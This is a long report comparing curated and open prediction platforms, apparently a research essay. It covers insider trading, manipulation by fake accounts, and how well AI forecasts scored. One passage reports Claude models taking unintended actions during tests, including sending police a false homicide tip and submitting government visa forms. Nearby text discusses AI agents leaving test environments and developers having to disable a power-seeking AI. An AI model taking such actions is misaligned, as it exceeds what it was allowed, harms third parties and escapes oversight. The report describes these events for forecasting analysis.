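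An insider's profits come from other traders' losses. If a trader leaves open an offer to sell "yes" at 10 cents, someone who has just learned that "yes" is nearly certain will take it. Sirolly and colleagues found support on Polymarket for the theory that traders who accept standing offers tend to be better informed than those who make them. If the people making offers expect to face insiders, they will offer worse prices or leave, and the market will become thinner. Insiders may therefore make the price on one question more accurate while weakening the market for later questions.

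Insider trading can also cause harm outside the market. A sudden jump in the price on a military raid could warn its targets. Betting also gives insiders who can influence an event a reason to do so, for instance by delaying a product launch they have bet against.

### Rules and penalties up to late 2026

Polymarket said it had spotted the trader in the Maduro case and alerted the Justice Department, according to Fortune (2026). By late May, it had also rewritten its rules to bar users from trading on a contract if they might have confidential information about it or could influence the outcome. The company claimed to be the only prediction platform whose cooperation had led to insider trading charges in the United States, Grantham-Philips reported.

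Fortune (2026) reported in March that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on Kalshi markets about his employer's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi fined him $20,000, suspended him for two years and reported the case to federal regulators, and his employer dismissed him.

The CFTC filed its own complaint against Van Dyke in April. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that this was the agency's first insider trading case over event contracts. It also mentions the "Eddie Murphy Rule", a nickname for a law against trading on confidential government information. The Google engineer also faces charges under the Commodity Exchange Act, along with wire fraud and money laundering. The Trump administration has sued several states for trying to regulate the exchanges themselves, which leaves more of the policing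 to federal agencies.

All these measures depend on identifying a trader afterwards. Investigators traced the Google engineer's cryptocurrency payments, and Kalshi found that its suspicious user worked for the company that made the videos. The protection comes from an operator who can watch trades, freeze accounts and cooperate with the police. An open site can have such an operator, as Manifold does. Augur has none, so nobody there could have suspended Van Dyke, regardless of who wrote the question.

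### How polls are exposed

Metaculus users cannot win each other's money, so inside information is worth much less there than on a market. An insider might gain reputation or a tournament prize. She would also have little influence on the forecast, which is a median, so her answer is one of many. A poll is therefore safer from insider trading than a market, but it also makes less use of what insiders know.

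Fake accounts are a greater danger to a poll. Suppose 40 people have answered a question, with an average of 20%, and someone opens ten more accounts that all say 99%. A simple average would jump to about 36%. The median moves less. If k fake accounts all give extreme answers in the same direction alongside n honest ones, the new median falls at the point in the honest forecasts, ranked towards that extreme, given by

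(1 + k/n) / 2

With k = 10 and n = 40, this is 0.625, so about 62% of the honest forecasts would be below the displayed forecast. That is a small change if the honest forecasts are close together. With only ten honest forecasters, the same ten accounts would push the median beyond nearly all of them. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so a burst of new accounts would move the displayed forecast more than the simple formula predicts.

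Someone who manipulates a poll with fake accounts loses no money, unlike a market manipulator. An honest forecaster who is sure that a market price is wrong can bet more to correct it, but in a poll she has only one vote, so the platform has to find the fake accounts itself.

Copying is a subtler problem. A forecaster can repeat the displayed median without doing any research, and her score will rarely be much worse than the crowd's. If many people do this, 100 forecasts may contain only 20 independent opinions, and an early distortion can persist because later users repeat it. Metaculus reduces the risk by hiding its median, but only at first. Copying is hard to measure because someone who copies the crowd looks the same as someone who agrees with it.

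### Question control or active traders?

The closest thing to a test of whether reviewing questions protects prices comes from Manifold's short-lived cash markets, whose questions staff had selected. Starting in December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the prices of 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the two groups still differed on each of the six days with complete data.

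Prices in these markets appeared to recover faster than in the main experiment, but that may only be because the markets were more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the price push in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. With so few markets, that difference could easily be chance. The test varied staff selection and real money together, so it can't separate their effects, but there is no sign that the combination protected prices.

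The same Kalshi staff listed both busy and thin markets on the 2024 US elections. In the presidential race, Kalshi was one of four markets without tight betting limits that had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three poll-based forecasts scored 0.241 or worse. But Kalshi also opened 24 contracts on House seats six days before the vote, which drew less than $250,000 in total. On those, Kalshi scored 0.241 and FiveThirtyEight's polling model 0.192. Anyone who trusted the model could have profited by trading against Kalshi's prices, yet too few people did so to correct them. These figures, from *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, measure accuracy rather than resistance to manipulation, and Kalshi supplied the trading data. Still, if too few traders correct an honest error in a price, they are unlikely to correct a manipulated one.

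The number of traders matters less than how actively they trade. Across Kalshi's election markets, people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions did not correlate with the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. A market made up of one-time traders could therefore have a poor price even if many people took part.

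Active traders do most to protect a price, and curation helps mainly by refusing subjects that invite abuse. It also helps indirectly, because a short list of questions concentrates traders in fewer markets. An open site with few traders could get some of that benefit by directing them to a small selection of its questions and showing an outside forecast beside each price, while still letting anyone add questions.

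## How well has each design served forecasting of advanced AI?

AI is hard to forecast under both designs because it changes faster than the questions people write about it. A test that looks hard when a question opens may be nearly solved by the deadline. People who agree on what an AI system can do may still disagree on whether to call it general intelligence. In the several curated projects that have scored their AI forecasts, forecasters mostly underestimated AI's abilities, although the crowd on one Metaculus question expected "weakly general" AI too soon.

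### Tests that wear out

Many AI questions are settled by scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems researchers use to compare models. Anyone can look up the score, so these questions are easy to settle, but they become less useful as scores approach 100%. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts.

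By about September 2026, 755 people on Metaculus had forecast the highest score that any AI would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. Readers will learn little about how capable the models are from where in that range the score falls. To write a benchmark question that stays useful for two years, an author has to guess which test will still be hard by then.

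Forecasters also misread benchmark progress while scores are low. Todd says some of his own forecasts were too low because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 5% and doubles every six months, it reaches 40% after 18 months, but someone who extended the first five-point rise in a straight line would predict 20%.

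A question can last longer if it settles on an index that combines many tests. According to Astral Codex Ten, MNX, the exchange founded by two people from Manifold, offers a contract on the highest score any AI will reach in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI compiles the index and can add harder tests as AIs master the old ones. Traders then have to trust Epoch AI's choice of tests as well as the scores.

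### What counts as general AI?

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a question on when somebody would announce the first "general" AI system. The criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, require a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio files with humans and the AI and try to identify the AI. The same system must direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

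The question can settle if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or if a committee decides by majority vote. The committee would consist of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks, so the opinions of three people may decide the question despite its long, strict criteria.

The model car requirement could delay the answer for years, since an AI that did every office job as well as a person would still not count until it could also build the car. The Turing test is a problem because an AI passes by convincing experts that it is human, and AI companies have reasons to train their models not to do this. Manifold's main market on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *AGI When?*, has about 1,100 traders and resolves by a similar test. In March 2026 one trader sold their position, complaining on Manifold that a "yes"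 would require someone to bother running the test and a company to build a badly misaligned model.

Metaculus's median date for general AI has moved by years while the question stayed the same. The median was April 2030 in early 2025, according to Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It was April 2033 in February 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy. By about September 2026 it was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

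Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. In about September 2026, its median forecast was September 2027, nine months earlier than the median in June 2026. On a separate question, 357 people gave a median forecast of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians of separate questions don't add up exactly, and the questions drew different numbers of people. Still, the order makes sense if forecasters think a machine will outthink humans before one can pass every item on the 2020 list.

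Users of an open site can create a question about whether a curated question's criteria are sound. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the AI that triggers Metaculus's question AGI. It stood at 76%, suggesting that an AI may be able to meet the criteria without being generally intelligent. With only seven traders, the price is weak evidence, but a dissatisfied user could hardly have opened such a question on a curated site.

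Small AI questions also need careful definitions. One question in the forecasting contest that Metaculus and the blog Astral Codex Ten held for 2026 was about AI-made songs reaching the top 20. One of the blog's readers, who had seen only the short version, gave probabilities from 5% to 80%, depending on whether a human could write the lyrics or sing. Another reader pointed out that the full criteria were one click away.

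### Outcomes that may never settle

A Metaculus listing from about September 2026 includes 21 questions about AI, 11 of which concern conditions five years after AGI, such as employment, poverty and economic growth. If general AI arrives on the median forecast date, these 11 will settle in late 2035. If they take their starting date from the general-AI question, a dispute over its model-car requirement would delay them all.

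On one curated site, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, but only 41 had forecast the human population five years after its arrival, and 18 had forecast income per person. Curation can keep questions clearly worded without drawing many forecasters to distant subjects.

The median forecast from 168 people was a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Although a poll involves no money, it has the same weakness as a market on this question. Nobody would receive a score after an extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should answer 0% whatever she believes. The 1% therefore depends on people answering honestly without a reward.

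### Markets that rest on one person's judgment

*Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft questions for forecasters, sorts them partly by site. According to the list, fewer of the questions would suit Metaculus, which wants explicit and rigorous wording, than Manifold, which has an "anything goes" attitude. A council of judges would decide the outcome of many of the questions.

Daniel Reeves, a Manifold user and moderator, went further and asked the crowd to help him write the definition. He opened Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* because he wanted a market on human-level intelligence that a technicality couldn't decide. He started from a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person for jobs done on a computer. He marked the definition as unfinished and told people not to trade until they had asked enough questions to be satisfied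 with it, but some traded anyway. Manifold's software added AI-written summaries of his comments to the description, and Reeves warned readers not to believe them.

Reeves was betting in the market himself. He promised to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. One trader sold their position, saying that people should not bet where the outcome needs a judgment call. Reeves replied that he creates markets mainly to bet in them. He would rather trust an author who has a stake and promises to be open about it than one who has no stake but writes vague criteria. His argument works for authors with a reputation to protect, but a newcomer to the site cannot easily tell who those authors are.

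Promises like his also depend on the author staying around. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving 341 traders with nobody to interpret the terms. The market was one of 25 with the same criteria, which defined AGI partly by its ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". Reeves, acting as a moderator, looked for a clearer definition to adopt and disclosed that he was betting heavily against AGI in these markets.

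His first proposal was to copy the Turing test market. Some traders objected that this would drop the requirement to learn, and they had bet on "no" because of that requirement. One suggested cancelling all the markets and starting again. Another replied that taking back profits years later would damage the site. A third defended the original description, saying on Manifold that it did more in three sentences than Metaculus's questions did in three pages.

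The dispute had little effect on the price at first. "Yes" was at 5% in April 2025 and 1.1% that autumn, because almost nobody expected AI to meet any of the proposed definitions by the end of the year. The dispute matters more for the later markets in the series, where an AI might meet one definition and fail another. Metaculus would cope better with a missing author because it has permanent administrators. But its general-AI question also lets the author vote and choose two experts, so losing that person would remove one of the three ways to resolve the question.

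### Weekly bets on the best AI

The real-money exchanges offer bets on model rankings, which avoids the need to define intelligence. In Asterisk, Schwarz counted a few dozen AI markets, with $25 million in trading on which companies would have the top models on certain dates. That is less than 1% of the $3.8 billion he counted in markets on war, disease and other risks.

Kalshi settles its weekly "Best AIs this week?" markets using Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The wording is mostly unambiguous, and anyone can check the result. But according to Schwarz, AI experts do not consider the votes a credible measure of ability, because they don't test performance on objective tasks. A one-week forecast is also too short-term to help a company choose a supplier or an official design a regulation. Schwarz concluded that the markets were too poor to help anybody make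 a decision.

Schwarz had expected more of AI markets than of most others, since companies and governments clearly want better information about the technology. He still thinks this demand could produce better markets. He also suspects that many short-term markets only bring out what insiders already know, while a question that runs for years can draw out new thinking.

Kalshi's staff curate these questions and word them clearly, but the subject is of little use for forecasting advanced AI. Kalshi earns fees from trading, so it has good reason to prefer questions that settle every week.

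### How curated AI forecasts scored

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its own record on AI after someone claimed that its forecasts were close to chance. The analysis covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The questions included AI laws, export bans, funding and company strategy as well as AI capabilities. The median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

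Both scores beat the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, but that is a weak baseline. If only a third of the questions ended in "yes", forecasting one-third on every question would have scored 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222, which is much closer to the crowd's score. Luck also has a large effect on a score based on 64 questions. Metaculus simulated outcomes for a perfectly calibrated crowd and found that such a crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

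Metaculus also scored 88 questions with numeric or date answers, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score averages the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no version of a question, such as "Will the figure be below 10?" or "Will the figure be below 11?" The median forecast scored 0.096, while treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172.

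Whoever sets the range affects this comparison. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and the answer turns out to be y, the forecaster who treats all values as equally likely scores

(y³ + (1 − y)³) / 3

This gives 0.083 when the answer is in the middle and 0.333 when it is at either end. A badly placed range can therefore make any informed crowd look skilful. The analysis is still good evidence that Metaculus's forecasts were better than uninformed guesses. But it covers only questions that resolved by 2023, before the fastest progress, and Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts.

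The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, set questions with much longer horizons. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part from June to October 2022, with rewards for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were superforecasters with proven records, and others were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

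According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that later occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%. This measure counts only developments that happened, so a forecaster who gave every possible development a high probability would also score well. Even so, both groups thought the actual outcomes unlikely.

FRI hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The same summary gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, and the debates hardly brought the groups closer. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is only a weak reason to give their lower figure less weight, since being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't imply being wrong about its danger.

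FRI then set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same kinds of people every month. The second round ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and received answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts were computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and policy institute staff.

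Curation let staff at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ask about a mechanism step by step. Some experts think that AI systems that help build better AI systems could set off an explosion in abilities. To track that possibility, staff designed questions for the fourth round on AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centre construction, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Staff can also repeat questions to see how opinions have moved, as they did in the eighth round with one from the first, a year earlier, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

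*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' answers came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people, neither of which a median shows. Most of the panel's forecasts were also far below what leaders of AI companies were warning of.

### Eighteen months of forecasts against results

Todd checked forecasts made since early 2025, including his own answers to LEAP. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Reading a leader's prediction of six months as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

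Forecasters look more accurate in a second review. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey answers with benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median answer was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on several other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The table combines figures from the two reviews. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. The METR time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time.

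| Measure and deadline | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% (Epoch AI's survey) | 72.6% |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
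| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, and most people's were lower still, so the typical panelist missed by even more. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers thought extreme, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But overall, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

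One wrong belief about the pace of AI progress could have caused all of these misses, because better models raise benchmark scores, lengthen the tasks that AI can finish and bring in revenue. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, which gave him a reason to notice fast progress, but he reported his own errors along with everyone else's. He also credited most forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

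### What Manifold's AI prices were worth

Evidence about Manifold's AI markets is more piecemeal. Schwarz could not compare the exchanges with Manifold or Metaculus because they shared too few questions. Comparison is even harder for AI questions because their deadlines are long. When the research group AI Impacts reviewed forecasting sites, it knew of only two Manifold markets on the year human-level AI would arrive. Manifold's users have since opened many more, but most can't settle for years.

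Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* has passed its deadline. It drew 268 traders and stood at 29% in March 2025. Its author took the idea from Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, whose median was then 18 October 2025. That question was still open in September 2026, so Metaculus's median was at least eleven months too early, whereas Manifold's traders had thought the event unlikely by the end of 2025. One Manifold trader did well by betting on "no" because of the resolution criteria rather than the pace of AI progress. The criteria require a single system and include Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game.

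The market was also flawed, because its outcome depended on what "industry experts" agreed. Another trader wanted to bet but refused on those terms, calling such experts biased.

Both sites have also covered the wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether an AI will pass a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029. Manifold quotes a Metaculus forecast of about 88% from when Manifold's main AGI market opened. In June 2026 Reeves's market on the wager stood at 54%, with 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*. Because the dates differ, the gap is weak evidence of which crowd forecasts better. Since the earlier forecast, traders have had time to notice that companies don't want to build an AI that can pass as human.

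Metaculus and Manifold can also seem to disagree because they summarize forecasts differently. Metaculus publishes a median date, while Manifold's page shows an average, which a few people betting on the 2040s can pull later without moving the median much. A trader noticed that Manifold's main AGI market displayed 2031 even though its probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general-AI question had an average of 2036, from only 23 traders, but its median could have been much earlier.

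### Did anyone ask about the events of 2026?

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Its AI agents had found the proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). LEAP had asked about this a year before. The question covered an AI that would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, so an argument over how much credit humans deserved could not easily spoil it. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, Murphy and colleagues report. If the chance were the same every year for 15 years, that would be

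1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

or about 6% a year. Most experts probably expected the chance to grow over time, so their figure for the first year would have been lower still.

Events given a 6% chance should happen about one time in seventeen, so a single one is weak evidence against a forecaster. But Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted it.

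On Manifold, Reeves had opened a related market on whether AI would be superhuman at solving mathematical problems before 2030, assuming AGI had not yet arrived. In June 2026 it stood at 26%, with 107 traders. Solving one famous problem might not satisfy Reeves's criteria. Still, that probability suggests these traders did not expect AI to overtake mathematicians soon.

The two other events happened inside companies. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These included sending police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitting forms on a US government visa website. Anthropic decided to disconnect its internal tests from the live internet. None of the 21 AI questions in the Metaculus listing is about agents acting outside their tests, though the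 site has many other questions.

A good question about such incidents would be hard to write. "Will an AI agent leave its test environment in 2026?" could resolve only if the company noticed the action, recognised it as an escape and published it. Forecasters would mostly be judging how open the company is, and its employees would know the answer first. Better criteria would specify which kinds of report count and set a deadline for those reports some months after the period ends.

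OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity Props*, a market that an AI program manages, gave a 6% chance that at least the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 to restrict frontier AI research because of extinction risks. A pause by a single company would not have counted. A user could have opened a separate market on lab pauses without permission, but would first have had to think of the question.

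Commercial exchanges had better coverage when an event affected a company's value. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. Polymarket already had a market on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion that year. Astral Codex Ten reports that the price fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. Alexander had expected more damage, and the prices largely persuaded him that the label would do little harm. The market was useful for judging Anthropic's business, but a valuation is weak evidence of whether its models are safe.

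### Were the questions or the forecasters at fault?

Errors in forecasts of AI abilities came mostly from the forecasters rather than the questions. In FRI's tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, so wording can't explain why the experts gave the actual progress two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores also differed, although the benchmark was the same and its scores were public. The forecast from Epoch AI's survey for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most LEAP panelists, expected a lower score for the end of 2026.

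Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had stopped averaging the two trends by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Letting users write the questions would not have corrected the mistake, because the same people would have answered the new questions with the same belief.

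The choice of questions may have made the errors look larger. People seldom ask about a test that AI has already passed, so benchmark questions concentrate on tests where scores have the most room to rise. Forecasters whose predictions stay close to the old trend will then be wrong in the same direction repeatedly. Adding questions on factories, hospitals or employment, where change has been slower, would have given a more balanced picture of their judgment.

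Wording had a greater effect on the forecast dates for general AI. The weakly general AI question required a single unified system to handle language tasks, exams and an old video game, so forecasters could be right about AI's rapid progress and still pick too early a date. Curators had accepted these strict criteria. A loosely worded market might have resolved sooner, but only if traders trusted its author to decide the outcome.

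For the false tip and the lab pause, the hardest part was thinking of the question in time. Open creation helps there because it draws on more people's worries, although somebody still has to find a public source that can settle the answer. On benchmark questions, curators could help forecasters by showing past scores beside the question, with a trend line that allows for doubling.

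## Can mixed designs or AI-written questions do better?

An open site can collect thousands of questions, but forecasters have time for only some, so somebody has to judge which ones are worth asking. A useful test is how much a question's answer should change people's beliefs about a larger outcome.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to a larger outcome, such as an AI-caused catastrophe by 2040, and two earlier events could serve as indicators. Indicator A has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 20% if it did. Indicator B has only a 1% chance of happening but would raise the forecast to 90%.

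If an indicator doesn't happen, belief in the larger outcome should fall slightly, because today's 10% has to be the average of what forecasters would believe in the two cases:

if A doesn't happen: (0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20) / 0.7 ≈ 0.057  
if B doesn't happen: (0.10 − 0.01 × 0.90) / 0.99 ≈ 0.092

The expected squared change in belief is then

A: 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.10)² + 0.7 × (0.057 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.0043  
B: 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.10)² + 0.99 × (0.092 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.0065

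B is worth about 50% more than A by this measure, even though B will almost certainly not happen. The measure is the expected improvement in a forecaster's Brier score on the larger outcome once she knows the answer. With a forecast of 10%, she expects a score of 0.09. Knowing about A would lower that to about 0.086, and knowing about B would lower it to about 0.084.

Another common measure reverses the ranking. It defines the uncertainty in a probability p as

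−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This measure is in bits. A coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, a certainty has none, and a 10% chance has 0.469. On average, learning the answer to A removes 0.031 bits of uncertainty, and learning the answer to B removes 0.026. The squared measure weights every percentage point equally, while this one gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, and most of B's jump is away from those extremes. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CruxBench* that different measures of a question's value can rank the same questions differently.

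The choice between A and B depends on what someone would do with the answer. Suppose the outcome would cause $100 million of damage, and a $50 million precaution would prevent it. The precaution isn't worth buying whether the outcome's probability is 10% or 20%, so the answer to A wouldn't change the decision. If B happens, buying the precaution saves $40 million on average, and B has a 1% chance of happening, so the answer to B is worth $400,000. If the precaution costs only $15 million, the answer to A is worth $1.5 million and the answer to B $750,000. Curators who know their client's options can make this calculation, but a stranger proposing a question usually can't.

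### Questions drawn from expert interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used the second measure to compare questions from experts with popular ones on Metaculus and Manifold. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and related risks and 3 superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then thought of events by about 2030 that would raise their estimate a lot, chose the best one, and gave their new estimate if it happened. They did the same for two later dates. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

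FRI's staff wrote the resolution criteria after the interviews, so the experts did not have to. One expert worried that AI would lock many people out of some important part of public life. Staff turned this into a question with several possible triggers by 2030, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The interviews produced 75 questions.

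Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and FRI used their estimates, along with rankings from a few stand-ins for the experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

A sceptic who starts at 0.25% has only about 0.025 bits of uncertainty to lose, while an expert who starts at 17% has about 0.66. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each person's expected fall in uncertainty by their starting uncertainty. In the example above, A would score 6.7% and B 5.5%. The table shows average scores from the superforecasters.

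| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
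| An AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Platforms | 0.27% |
| A question about AI and movies, the busiest of those from Manifold | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

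Much of the interview questions' advantage may come from selection. FRI chose most of them because they had done well in the quick round, and the platform questions because they were popular. Two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the list averaged 0.14%, about the same as the ten platform questions (0.12%). Interviews may therefore produce a few excellent questions among many ordinary ones. The quick round was also a poor filter, since it eliminated the question that ended up scoring highest, which FRI added back in a later survey.

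The comparison also depends on who judges the questions. The eight superforecasters were all sceptical of extinction from AI, and one strong opinion raised the ranking of the question about people being shut out. A separate group of experts, who rated some of the questions, ranked a Metaculus question on when machines would match human intelligence third out of 13, while the superforecasters ranked it near the bottom.

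These estimates are hard to make. Someone who gives extinction a 0.25% chance and an indicator a 10% chance can't consistently put extinction above 2.5% if the indicator happens, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. Participants often broke this rule at first and were asked to revise their answers. Nobody can check the estimates before 2030, when researchers can at least see whether people change their minds as they predicted.

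FRI also asked interviewees for events that were at least 10% likely, which would have excluded indicator B. The rule keeps people from naming only spectacular disasters, but it leaves out rare events that would settle the question.

The interviews did widen the range of subjects. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of a larger sample from the platforms. Questions about AI's abilities and investment in it made up 36% of the interview set and 48% of the platform sample. An FRI researcher judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of the experts' 31 ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

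FRI then gave the best questions to an open crowd. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists the extinction question, four indicators, and pairs of questions that combine them. In each pair, forecasters estimate the risk if the indicator happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that such complex questions might be less fun to answer and so attract fewer people. The method also takes a lot of work, including 24 interviews and a team of question writers. The experts were much less willing to judge questions than to suggest them.

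### Templates, requests and sponsors on the exchanges

Three commercial exchanges have each loosened a different part of the process. The cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid opened prediction markets in May 2026. At first, the validators who run its blockchain approved every listing, according to The Defiant. The Block's *Hyperliquid's HIP-4 to support permissionless deployment for outcome markets* (2026) reports that in July the company announced its plan for templates approved by vote and a stake of 500,000 HYPE, the exchange's own token.

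The new system had not reached real users by August 2026. Hyperliquid's programming guide, *HIP-4 deployer actions*, marked the functions as "Testnet-only", meaning they worked only on a trial copy of the blockchain. According to the guide, a template fixes the structure of the question's text, the names of the two sides, and the type of each item the author fills in.

A template such as "Will the top score on [test] reach [number] by [date]?" would suit the earlier question about coding test T. Validators could check the wording once, and authors could reuse it for hundreds of tests. But an author who wanted to ask whether an AI agent would send the police a false tip would first need validators to approve a new template. A template also can't stop an author from entering a pointless number.

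The stake favours subjects that attract a lot of trading. Under the plan, an author can receive up to half of the fees from her markets. If her locked tokens earn nothing and she could make 4% a year elsewhere, she gives up 20,000 HYPE a year. To break even, she would need her markets to produce at least 40,000 HYPE a year in fees. Football markets could produce that much, but a question on a neglected risk probably couldn't.

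Kalshi has created a market at a customer's request. It had planned to let the public bet on flight cancellations at airports, but Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi dropped the plan in July. People on social media feared that someone would disrupt an airport to win a bet, and FlightAware, a flight-tracking service, refused to let Kalshi use its data. Less than two weeks later, Kalshi announced a much narrower contract on whether more than half of the flights into New York's JFK airport would be cancelled on 22 and 23 October.

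The company NEXTPredict, which was holding a conference in New York on those dates, asked for the contract and paid $12,000. The trading firm Susquehanna agreed to pay $3 million if the flights were cancelled, according to *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with new JFK airport wager* (Roberts, 2026). Only Kalshi's roughly 1,000 institutional customers could trade. Bomb threats, cyberattacks and laser incidents would lead to refunds.

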